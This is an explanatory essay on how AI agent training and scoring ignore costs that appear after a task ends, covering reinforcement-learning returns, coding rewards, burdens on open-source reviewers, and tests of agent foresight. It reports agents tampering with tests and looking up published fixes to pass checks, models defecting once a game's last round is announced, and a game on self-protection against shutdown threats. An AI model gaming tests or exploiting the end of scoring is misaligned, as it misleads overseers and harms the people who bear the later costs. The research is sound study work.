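# Who Bears the Costs That Appear After an AI Agent's Task Ends

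## How costs fall outside an agent's episode

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works through a task by taking one action after another and observing the result of each. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests. Other agents answer customers, trade securities or manage a simulated shop. A developer trains the model, and a deployer puts the agent to work. A supplier, often the same company as the developer, may sell the agent or its work to the deployer.

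All of these organisations judge agents mostly on tasks with a definite end. The agent is scored when the tests pass, the support ticket closes or the simulated year ends. But code that passed every test may prove hard to change six months later, a trading position may lose money after the simulation is over, and workers who leave a skill to the agent may lose it. A delayed cost is one that results from what the agent did but appears only after the scoring. Whether anyone takes it into account depends on what the score includes and on who bears the cost, two factors that are easily confused.

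### The return, the discount and the cut-off

The vocabulary for scoring agents comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard picture. At each step the agent observes something of its environment and chooses an action by a rule called its policy, and the action earns a reward, which may be zero or negative. An episode is one run of this kind, from its start to the point of scoring. The horizon is how far ahead a score, an agent or an organisation counts consequences. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards up to the last step H, each with a weight attached:

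G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … + γᴴ·r(H)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and a cost is a negative reward. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to finish sooner. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction will end at the next step, so that later rewards count for less because they may never arrive.

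If the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on continue forever, they add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as a rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent looks, which is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The rule is loose because the weight is still 0.37 at step 100 and 0.13 at step 200, so a large enough cost well beyond the effective horizon can still determine which action is best.

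Discounting shrinks a later cost, but ending the episode at step H excludes any cost that comes after it. Murphy defines the return as zero from the end of the episode onwards, so a cost at step H has weight γᴴ and a cost one step later has no weight, whatever its size. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that 1/(1−γ) plays much the same part in performance bounds for endless tasks as H plays in tasks of fixed length, but this similarity is misleading for delayed costs.

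### One reward, at the end

For language-model agents, costs fall outside the episode almost entirely because the episode ends before the costs appear. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older way of training language models on human preferences, in which an episode ends after a single response. Agentic training extends the episode over many actions, but the episode still ends, and the reward usually comes only then.

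*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers set up reinforcement learning for language models. It found that nearly all frameworks use a discount factor of γ = 1 and rarely try other values. In many of them, every reward before the last is zero, so the return from any step equals the final reward, however long the episode took. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup as typical for training on checkable tasks. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the cut-off in its mathematics by giving one reward when the interaction terminates, setting γ = 1, and assigning a value of zero to everything after termination. The paper is about how to divide credit for the final reward among an agent's turns, and it treats the zero as a routine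 assumption.

*AgentConductor* (2026) is one exception. It rewards its code-writing system on every turn and trains it on the discounted sum, but that sum also stops at the last turn. Changing γ would not help in the usual set-up either. Yang and colleagues point out that a γ below 1 would shrink the final reward for longer responses and so favour short ones. Adjusting γ would strengthen or weaken the agent's incentive to finish quickly, but its later costs would still count as zero.

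*SWE-Master* (2026) describes how a coding agent of the same name was trained on real software faults. In each episode, the agent works in a sealed copy of the project and submits a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. The reward is 1 if the patch passes all the unit tests for that fault and 0 if it fails any. An episode is limited to 150 turns and 90 minutes. If the agent runs out of turns, time or text before it submits, the system submits whatever changes the agent has made and halves the reward.

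Two patches that both pass therefore earn the same reward, even if one is messy. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) argues formally that a pass/fail reward puts all successful runs into one class and so cannot rank them by patch quality. The budget can even make the messy patch score higher. If tidying the code takes the agent past its limit, a correct and careful patch earns 0.5, while a correct and hasty one earns 1.

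A test suite is a proxy measure, which people use because they cannot directly measure what they want. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's language models, argues that every automatic check on an agent is a proxy for what its user intends, and that training widens the gap between the two because the model learns to exploit it. The team found agents looking up published fixes and tampering with tests. It then screened the training tasks for quality, monitored the agents' behaviour, and measured the results on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. The share of tasks solved by such cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

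That greatly improves the proxy but doesn't change when the agent is scored. As the Qwen Team observes, rewards from tests depend only on the final state of the code. An agent can therefore create delayed costs without cheating. It can do exactly what its instructions ask, pass a fair and thorough set of tests, and still leave code that is hard for the next engineer to work with.

None of this proves that the agents themselves have horizon myopia, which is behaviour that gives too little weight to consequences beyond some point in time. That has to be tested separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models discounted the future less steeply than people do, though inconsistently. The cut-off means only that this kind of training gives an agent no reason to avoid delayed costs, and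 that this kind of score doesn't warn the agent's buyers about them.

### Two patches

Suppose an agent can fix a fault in two ways. Patch A passes its tests and the project merges it into its code, but 120 days later someone has to spend 12 hours repairing the problems it caused. Patch B passes the same tests, takes 3 more hours of work now and causes no problems later. A pass/fail reward scores the two patches equally. If a finer score counted hours of work, the result would depend on how it treated future hours.

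| How the score treats later hours | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the merge | 0 | 3 | A |
| Runs past day 120, no discounting | 12 | 3 | B |
| Runs past day 120, daily γ of 0.99 | 3.6 | 3 | B |
| Runs past day 120, daily γ of 0.98 | 1.1 | 3 | A |

The discounted figures are 12 × 0.99¹²⁰ and 12 × 0.98¹²⁰. The choice changes at a daily γ of about 0.9885, an effective horizon of about 87 days. Both discount rates are very steep by commercial standards. A firm that discounts money at 10% a year has a daily γ of about 0.9997, so the repair still counts as 11.6 hours. An ordinary business that counted the repair at all would readily choose B.

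Patch A wins in two rows of the table, for different reasons. With a daily γ of 0.98, A wins because the repair is fairly small. If the repair took more than about 34 hours, B would win that row too. If scoring stops at the merge, A wins even when the repair takes a year.

Patch A can still be the better choice. It leaves behind technical debt, which is extra future work caused by a change that met an immediate need, and like other debt it can be worth taking on. The example assumes that the repair is certain. If only one patch in five like A needed the 12-hour repair, the expected repair time would be 2.4 hours, and A would be the better choice even without discounting. The break-even chance is one in four. To learn the actual rate, someone has to track patches like A after the merge and count how many need the repair.

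Researchers have begun to measure what happens after the task ends. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that agents' code can affect later maintenance and calls for tests that reach beyond the completed task. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 26,283 merged contributions in real projects for 90 days each. That is much longer than an hour and a half, but it would still end a month before the repair of patch A. Every measurement has a cut-off, and where it has to stop early, the people who run it can add a terminal value, an estimate of the gains and losses still to come, instead of counting them as zero.

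### Who pays for the twelve hours

So far we have counted the hours of repair without saying who does the work or pays for it. In the first case, the code belongs to the deployer, whose own engineers do the repair and whose budget covers their wages. We call this a score gap, because the cost is missing from the agent's score but is still paid by the organisation that chose the agent.

Now suppose the deployer used the agent to send patch A to an open-source project that volunteers maintain. The volunteers spend the 12 hours, so the cost is missing from the deployer's accounts as well as the agent's score. The omission from the accounts is an accounts gap. A cost with both gaps is unpriced, meaning that it changes neither the agent's score nor the accounts of those who chose to use the agent.

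Economists call what happens to the volunteers an externality, an effect of a decision on people who are not party to it that the price does not capture. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. *Air pollution*, a CORE Econ textbook chapter, traces them to property rights and contracts that are absent or do not cover the effect. The volunteers have no contract with the deployer, so they have no contractual basis for billing it.

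Some evidence that work moves in this way predates agents. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects after GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, released a preview of its code-suggestion tool Copilot in June 2021. They compared projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. Occasional contributors made 43.5% more commits (recorded changes), and submissions needed 2.4% more rework before acceptance. The experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Copilot was much weaker than today's agents, and Microsoft's projects are not typical of volunteer work, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over, but their direction matters more here. Total output rose, so a count of output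 alone would have missed the added review and rework.

More recent accounts concern contributions that AI tools wrote largely on their own. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that reviewers' time is like a shared pasture, because each contributor gains by sending one more change while all the reviewers share the work of checking it. They mention a team in which six reviewers faced 30 proposed changes a day. They also report that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended its rewards for reports of security faults in January 2026 because plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports were taking up its reviewers' time. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), the share of valid reports had fallen to about 5% by July 2025.

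Better models have changed the problem without removing it. Baltes and colleagues write that by October 2026, curl's maintainer found that invented faults had largely disappeared from the reports. Accurate reports still arrived in large numbers, and they were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. A report can pass any test of correctness and still take more of a volunteer's time than necessary.

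*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said that their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it came with a clear reason, evidence of checking and a person who would answer for it after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, which creates extra work that the paper calls "reviewability debt". These are stated attitudes, not observed behaviour, but they suggest that reviewers do not object to AI authorship as such, and that part of the extra work is avoidable because the sender could supply what is missing with less effort than the reviewer.

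The same two gaps appear outside software, but the costs fall on people other than the volunteers. The table lists who is likely to bear several kinds of delayed cost. Who bears them in a given case depends on the applicable contracts and law.

| Delayed cost | Who may bear it | Where it is missing | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and slower changes in the deployer's own code | The deployer | Score | Scoring that follows the code through later changes |
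| Checking and reworking contributions to open-source projects | Volunteer maintainers, core developers | Score and accounts | Projects' rules for contributors; funding from firms that use the code |
| Trading losses after the last scored day, on the deployer's own money | The deployer | Score | Longer tests, or a terminal value for open positions |
| The same losses on clients' money | Clients; the deployer through lost fees or claims | Score, and most of the accounts | Contracts with clients, liability law |
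| A wrong answer behind a closed support ticket | The customer; the deployer if the customer complains or leaves | Score, and part of the accounts | Counting reopened tickets; consumer law |
| Skills that workers lose | Workers and their later employers; the deployer while they stay | Score, and part of the accounts | Measuring skill over time; terms of employment, public policy |
| A security hole in software on sale | Users and the public | Score, and most of the accounts | Liability law, insurance |

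Better scoring can close a score gap where the deployer bears the cost, because the deployer then wants the better score and will pay for it. But the developer, who designs the training, learns of the deployer's repairs late, if at all. After 120 days, the developer may well have replaced the model. The firm's accounts can also hide the cost from the people who chose the agent. Baltes and colleagues describe companies that reward the number of changes and so produce more of them for the same number of reviewers. The wages for the extra reviewing are recorded in someone else's budget. Good measurement inside the firm would help a lot here, because the firm that loses the money can also change its practices.

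An accounts gap is harder to close. A developer could train an agent to spare volunteers' time with the same methods that would spare the deployer's, but it has no customer for the result. When outsiders do the repair, patch B takes 3 more hours of the deployer's time and saves it none later. Accurately forecasting the 12 hours of repair would not change that. Whoever chose patch A has to be made to bear some of the cost, whether by a project that refuses unexplained changes, a contract that delays part of the payment, or a court that awards damages. Leaving discounting aside, a deployer that expects to bear more than a quarter of the repair does better with patch B.

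## Testing whether an agent looks past the end of its task

An agent may avoid delayed costs even when its score leaves them out, but only a test can show whether it does. Researchers call agents short-sighted, or myopic, for at least three faults. An agent may know about a later cost but give it too little weight. It may plan too few steps ahead to discover the cost. Or it may weigh costs and plan well until it knows the task is about to end, then change its behaviour because nothing that happens afterwards can affect its score.

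Any of these could lead an agent to choose patch A, the quick fix that needs 12 hours of repair on day 120, but the remedies differ. Longer simulation helps an agent that plans too little, but not one that already knows about the repair. An agent even needs foresight to exploit the end of a task, since it has to work out what the end implies.

| Form of horizon myopia | Test | Result that points to it |
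|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting | Choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later | The agent takes the sooner reward even when the later one is much larger |
| Shallow planning | Tasks in which the most attractive first move leads to a bad result | Success falls as the task needs more steps, and recovers when the agent simulates what follows |
| Endgame behaviour | Repeated games with an announced last round | Cooperation holds until the last round and then drops |

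### Choosing between sooner and later

Psychologists and economists measure how much weight people give to later outcomes by offering them a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. A reward r delayed by t days is worth λ(t)·r to the chooser, where λ(t) is the weight for that delay. The chooser takes the option with the higher value. Researchers usually model people's weights with a hyperbolic curve, λ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Under this curve, the daily rate of discounting is high at first and falls as the delay grows, unlike the constant daily discount γ.

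Suppose the offer is $50 today or $80 in 30 days. The two are worth the same to someone whose k is 0.02, because 80/(1 + 0.02 × 30) = 50. Anyone who waits has a k below 0.02, and anyone who takes the $50 has a k above it. Offers with other break-even points narrow the range. People's answers are rarely perfectly consistent, so the researcher looks for the k that best fits all the choices.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard questionnaire of 27 such pairs. The language models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human rate of about 0.013. The repair of patch A would count as 4.7 hours at the human rate and 7.5 hours at 0.005. Both figures exceed the 3 extra hours that patch B takes, so a person or model that knew about the repair and discounted work like money would pick B at either rate. Steep discounting therefore probably doesn't explain the delayed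 costs of language-model agents, at least if the questionnaire measures something stable.

Reasoning in writing before answering may not make a model more patient. When models did this, one with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) became more impatient, while one with 8 billion became more patient. In a test with deadlines, the same group offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. If the deadline is between one and five years away, only the smaller sum can arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the sums.

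Of the 30 models in that test, only frontier models such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the feasible option at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models reached that rate with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. Choosing money that arrives too late is the opposite of impatience, but it is still a failure to act on the stated horizon. Qwen3-4B did represent time horizons internally, since its activations for them formed ordered groups from seconds to centuries. Adding a fixed vector to those activations multiplied the odds that it favoured long-term answers by about 3.4. So a model can represent how far ahead an outcome lies without using that information when it chooses.

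### How many steps ahead an agent plans

An agent that doesn't discount later costs can still miss them if it never works out where its actions lead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language-model agents usually don't work this out, because step-by-step reasoning selects whatever action looks best at the current step. They tested the idea on questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. Each question came with a part of the network that was certain to contain a correct path, so missing information could not explain a failure.

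The researchers kept the model fixed, by default Llama 3.1 8B, and varied only how it chose its path. A greedy version took the step with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several of the best partial paths. A lookahead version simulated what would follow from each candidate step before choosing. As questions needed more steps, accuracy fell quickly for the greedy version and beam search, and more slowly for lookahead.

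Wang and colleagues also identified traps, which are first moves that score high immediately but lead to a poor part of the network. The greedy version and beam search often took them. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the three versions did about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all three failed. This is the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that most of the damage comes from the first decision rather than from the length of the task itself.

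The paper's proofs show why better scoring of single steps cannot guarantee a good result. If a step's score contains no information about later steps, someone can always construct a task in which the lower-scoring option leads to an arbitrarily large reward and the greedy agent earns nothing. Keeping more partial paths does not solve this, because enough high-scoring first moves can crowd out the best one. In some of these tasks, the agent can find the best path by simulating just one step ahead.

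One step is too few when the cost comes later than that. Wang and colleagues also analyse lookahead that stops before the end of a task, and a simple count shows why its depth has to keep pace with the horizon. Suppose an agent plans a task of H steps in blocks of k steps, finding the best path within each block and ignoring everything beyond it. It can lose value only by finishing a block in a bad position for the next one. If a bad position costs at most c, then the total loss is at most:

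c × (H/k − 1)

In a task of 100 steps, an agent that plans 10 steps at a time can lose up to 9c, one that plans 50 steps at a time can lose up to c, and one that plans all 100 loses nothing. If the task is ten times as long, the agent must plan ten times as far ahead to get the same guarantee. The bound is useful only if c is small. If a mistake is irreversible, c may be as large as everything still at stake, and a single bad block could lose all of it.

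These are all worst-case results, and they treat reasoning as a series of greedy choices. A model that compares several plans in writing before it acts already looks ahead to some extent, and today's models do this much better than Llama 3.1 8B. As a remedy, the paper proposes a planner called FLARE, which simulates possible futures, uses their outcomes to judge the first step, commits only to that step and then plans again. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often beat GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning.

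However, deeper planning helps with delayed costs only if the simulation runs past the end of the task. A planner that stopped simulating at the merge would still choose patch A, unless it added a terminal value for the repair.

### Telling discounting from shallow planning

Steep discounting and shallow planning can produce the same choice, since either one makes an agent pass up a later gain. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate them statistically with what they call the Preference-Behavior Model. It gives each agent a discount factor δ, which it estimates from the agent's choices, and a probability ω that the agent plans only one step ahead on any given decision. Leaving out random slips, the probability of an action a is:

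P(a) = (1 − ω)·P_full(a) + ω·P_one(a)

P_full is the probability of the action if the agent plans to the end of the game and discounts by δ each round, and P_one is its probability if the agent considers only the immediate result.

An agent's choices can show whether it discounts later gains or only sometimes plans to the end. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and returns G points in the next round, with no random variation. An agent with a δ of 0.5 that always plans to the end refuses whenever G is below 2 and accepts whenever G is above 2. An agent with no discounting and an ω of 0.5 accepts half the time for any G above 1. The experimenter should therefore vary G and repeat each choice, because a single choice, or many choices at one value of G, would not identify the cause.

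Abels and colleagues did both across three games about shared resources. They drew 500 scenarios for each game, ran 100 of them ten times and the rest once, and estimated δ and ω together with the agent's preferences, its consistency and its tendency to repeat itself. They tested three open models of about 30 billion parameters. Using all of these estimates predicted held-out choices better than assuming perfect planning did. Estimates from one game also helped predict play in the others.

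Questionnaires were much worse at predicting how the models played. The researchers gave the same models 15 sets of choices of the kind economists use to measure concern for other people and for the environment. The models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally in these choices, but gave their partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. The mismatch persisted in the final round, where there is no future left to plan for or discount, so weak planning cannot be the whole explanation.

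The questionnaires did not cover time preference, so the result doesn't contradict the patience that Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured. It is still a good reason not to infer an agent's conduct from its answers about sooner and later rewards until someone has compared the two. The method is also limited because the games lasted at most five rounds, which makes it hard to tell mild discounting from occasional shallow planning. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

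### What happens in a known last round

Experiments with known endings mostly use repeated games, especially the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

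Repetition can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a chance p of another, and that each player answers any defection by defecting forever. A player who always cooperates against such an opponent can expect 3/(1 − p) points. A player who defects now gets 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

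Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 0.5. Defection gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in each later round, so the players must expect at least one more round on average. With p at 0.8, cooperation yields 15 points and defection yields 9.

In a known last round, p is 0, so the threat can't be carried out, and defecting scores 5 while cooperating scores 3. If both players foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Submitting a patch is a last round of this kind for an agent whose scoring ends at the merge, so an agent that cuts corners there may understand its incentives perfectly.

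In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The study examined the endings of 7,668 ten-round sequences from the cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. The prompts stated the number of rounds. The measure is the cooperation rate in round 10 minus the rate in round 9, calculated from unrounded rates. The table gives it for some of the models.

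| Model | Cooperation in round 9 (%) | Cooperation in round 10 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6 | 56.9 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8 | 56.3 | −8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 | −28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 0.0 | −54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 1.5 | −45.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

Affonso sorts models into three types. Terminal cooperators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, still cooperate more than half the time in round 10, the last round. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate more than half the time in round 9 but less than 10% of the time in round 10. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, stay below 20% throughout. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round, which is less than terminal cooperators and more than strategic exploiters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and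 GPT-4.1 don't fit any of the three types.

The change between rounds is easy to misread by itself, because it is close to zero both for a model that cooperates to the end and for one that never cooperated. The samples for the frontier models are also small. Opus 4.6 played 72 sequences, so its rise of 1.4 points is a single game, whereas the fall for Sonnet 4.5 amounts to 25 games out of 87 and is unlikely to be chance. (The supplementary notes mention only 7 to 20 sequences per model, but the paper's table of trials lists between 56 and 616, and those do add up to 7,668.)

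The frontier models also played only against scripted opponents, some of which always defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. Its 57% cooperation rate in the last round may therefore reflect how many opponents were still cooperating more than its own willingness to cooperate. Against only cooperative opponents, the contrast with Gemini 3 Pro might well be larger.

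Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no endgame drop in contributions among much weaker models. The study tested Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round game with four players. Each player gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. The group gains from contributions, but the contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each one put in. People start by contributing about half their tokens and give roughly 0.9 fewer each round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

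When the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its usual amount at all but one randomness setting, and Teo treats the exception as noise. The model did respond to the description of the game, giving 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the prompt described an 80% chance of another round than when it described a fixed ten rounds. Teo concludes that the model recalls a habit suited to the type of game and does not reason back from the end. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix weakens this conclusion a little, because it describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds and then announces the last. If the experiment used that wording, the announcement was inconsistent with the rest of the prompt, which may be why the model didn't respond to it.

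Teo suggests that backward induction appears only in larger models, which would reconcile the two studies. That fits Gemini 3 Pro but not the Claude models, which are also large but whose cooperation mostly did not drop. Affonso notes that the Claude models' written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but concedes that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. A near-zero change in cooperation can mean that a model cannot work out what the ending implies, or that it can and cooperates anyway. To distinguish the two, a tester could separately ask the model which last move would earn it the most points.

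Models also showed little sign of planning around the final round in a different kind of game. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points, but attached a threat to the 3, such as a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion. A model that avoided the threat only to protect its later earnings should choose the 3 more often when the prompt announces the final round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it less often, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed.

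GPT-5 came closest to the prediction. Its aversion to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round, but the estimated effect had shrunk only from −0.20 to −0.16. Mikaelson and colleagues collected 10 answers per threat level in the final-round version, compared with 50 in the original, and the smaller sample alone could explain the lost significance. The game involved no partner, so its results for Claude concern self-protection and cannot confirm the cooperation pattern Affonso found.

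### From small games to deployed agents

Small games cost little to run, and they can reveal changes between versions of a model that its buyers would not otherwise notice. In Affonso's games, cooperation rates fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have since released newer models, and changes this large mean that old results don't reliably predict how a new version will behave. A deployer should test the version it intends to use, with its own instructions in the prompt.

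The games don't test whether an agent can foresee problems that appear after its task ends. Everything in a repeated game happens before the final score, and the sooner-or-later questions state every amount and date. A coding agent isn't given this information. It would have to foresee that a shortcut will slow someone down months later, estimate by how much, and work now to prevent it. An agent could pass every test described above and still fail to foresee the slowdown.

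Repeated games also don't separate how far ahead a player looks from how much it cares about others. A player who cooperates in the last round gives up 2 points so that a cooperative partner gets 3 instead of 0. That is generosity or obedience to a rule, and it is little evidence of how far ahead the player looks. Foresight alone could lead an agent to spare its deployer's engineers later problems, but sparing outside volunteers also takes concern for strangers.

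A closer test could use the two patches. In one version, the agent would read in its instructions that patch A will need 12 hours of repair on day 120. An agent that still chose A would be giving the repair too little weight, or ignoring the person who has to do it. In another version, the agent would have to infer the repair from the code, which would test its planning. Two more versions would be identical except that only one would mention a review on day 120. An agent that chose B only when it expected the review would be showing endgame behaviour. Even this test would be easier than real work, where an agent can correctly diagnose a delayed effect and still not change what it does.

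## Running an agent through months of simulated business

In a simulated business, an agent buys stock, sets prices and deals with customers over months of simulated time, and it has to discover for itself which decisions will lead to costs later. The designers wrote the rules, so they know which decisions those are and can calculate what a mistake cost.

Researchers have published results for recent models from three business simulations. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, in which an agent buys fresh produce for a wholesaler. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a subscription software company. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated and real businesses, the agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco.

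| | SMB Bench | CEO-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 90 days | 500 days | One year |
| Delayed effects | Short deliveries reduce later orders; empty shelves hide demand | Spending on the product pays off later; poor service harms reputation | Suppliers deliver late or close; customers demand refunds |
| Control runs | The same business without the delayed effects | Weaker or absent competitors, for one model | Repeat runs only |
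| Yardstick | Fixed rule, scripted expert, planner that knows the future | Fixed strategy | Estimate for a skilled human |
| Counted on the last day | Cash, saleable stock, debts, lost customer demand | Cash | Bank balance |

### The length of the run

A simulation has to run longer than the delays it is meant to test. In CEO-Bench, customers pay monthly, research projects take days or weeks, and poor service lowers the company's reputation, which slows the arrival of new customers. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 spent its starting cash of $1 million down to about $626,000 by day 30 but finished with $12.6 million, so a 30-day test would have recorded a loss.

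Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, and no model ended with more money than it started with. They conclude that most models are weak at short-term goals too. That may be true, but a new company with no customers might have few ways to make a profit in 50 days, and an agent that did almost nothing would have kept most of its million. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how much a good strategy could earn in that time.

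A long run reveals little about how an agent weighs later costs if the agent has forgotten its orders. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the original version of the vending test, found that every model had runs that broke down. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long, irrelevant loops. These breakdowns showed no clear link to when the model's context window, the text it can work with at once, filled up. Today's best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, according to Andon Labs, so their mistakes are more informative.

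Long runs are also expensive, which limits how often anyone repeats them. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of one simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and ranked the models by their best run. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $11.3 million, but it went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. A deployer runs its business only once, so it can't choose the best of three results.

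### Delayed effects and matched controls

In SMB Bench, the agent starts a new conversation each morning and has a notebook it has kept since the first day. It can search the sales records, compare suppliers' offers and place orders. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers that hold accounts.

Both kinds of customer can mislead the agent. A shopper who finds an empty shelf and leaves doesn't appear in the sales records, so low sales may mean that the agent bought too little. A restaurant that receives less than it ordered may order less in later weeks. In the simulation, three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short eventually reduce an account's volume by two-thirds.

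The agent can protect an account with a standing instruction, called cover, to buy any missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Deliveries completed this way often lose money. Like patch B, cover costs more now but prevents a larger loss later, provided that customers react to short deliveries.

Bansal and colleagues ran six simulated businesses in three versions each. Short deliveries don't affect later orders in the normal version, but they do in the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions. In the supplier-shock version, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. All three versions look identical to the agent on the first morning, so it can tell them apart only by what happens later. Sixteen models attempted each of the 18 resulting tasks three times, producing 859 scored runs.

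The normal version shows what an agent would have done anyway. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 extended cover by 13.2 percentage points in the customer-loss version, but it extended cover by 25.6 points in the normal version, where there was nothing to learn, so the first increase is not evidence of learning. None of the 15 models in this comparison increased its cover by a clearly larger amount in the customer-loss version. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with a difference of 20.2 points between the versions, but the 95% interval runs from −3.8 to 44.2.

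A comparison that starts on day 14 can miss models that learn sooner. By then, GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5% of its accounts' products in the customer-loss version and 77.5% in the normal one, so it may have learned within two weeks. Gemini 4 Argon had covered everything in both versions, which looks more like a habit. In one run, though, it experimented by covering two accounts on day 2 and comparing them on day 10 with the other four, whose orders had roughly halved. It covered those four the same morning.

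Grok 4.7 shows the opposite pattern. In both versions of the same store, it wrote that it had no evidence that short deliveries reduced future orders. That was harmless in the normal version. In the customer-loss version, its unprotected accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume, yet its notes still listed the question as open on the last day.

### From a written diagnosis to an order

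Bansal and colleagues read the notes and reasoning of nine models in the 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these quarters (21.4%), the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders. In 12 of those 69 (about one in six, or 3.7% of all 323), it also covered all six accounts within three days. Grok 4.7 accounts for 26 of the 69 diagnoses and none of the 12 prompt responses. Without it, the share of diagnoses followed by a prompt response is 28%.

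The 3.7% figure measures how often an agent found the problem during the quarter, recorded it and fixed it quickly. It doesn't measure how often customers were safe. An agent that covers every account on the first morning has no need to discover the problem later, and the audit doesn't count that early setting as a change of course. The figure also leaves out slow responses. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand for falling orders, and it turned on cover on day 71. An agent may also notice a link without writing it down.

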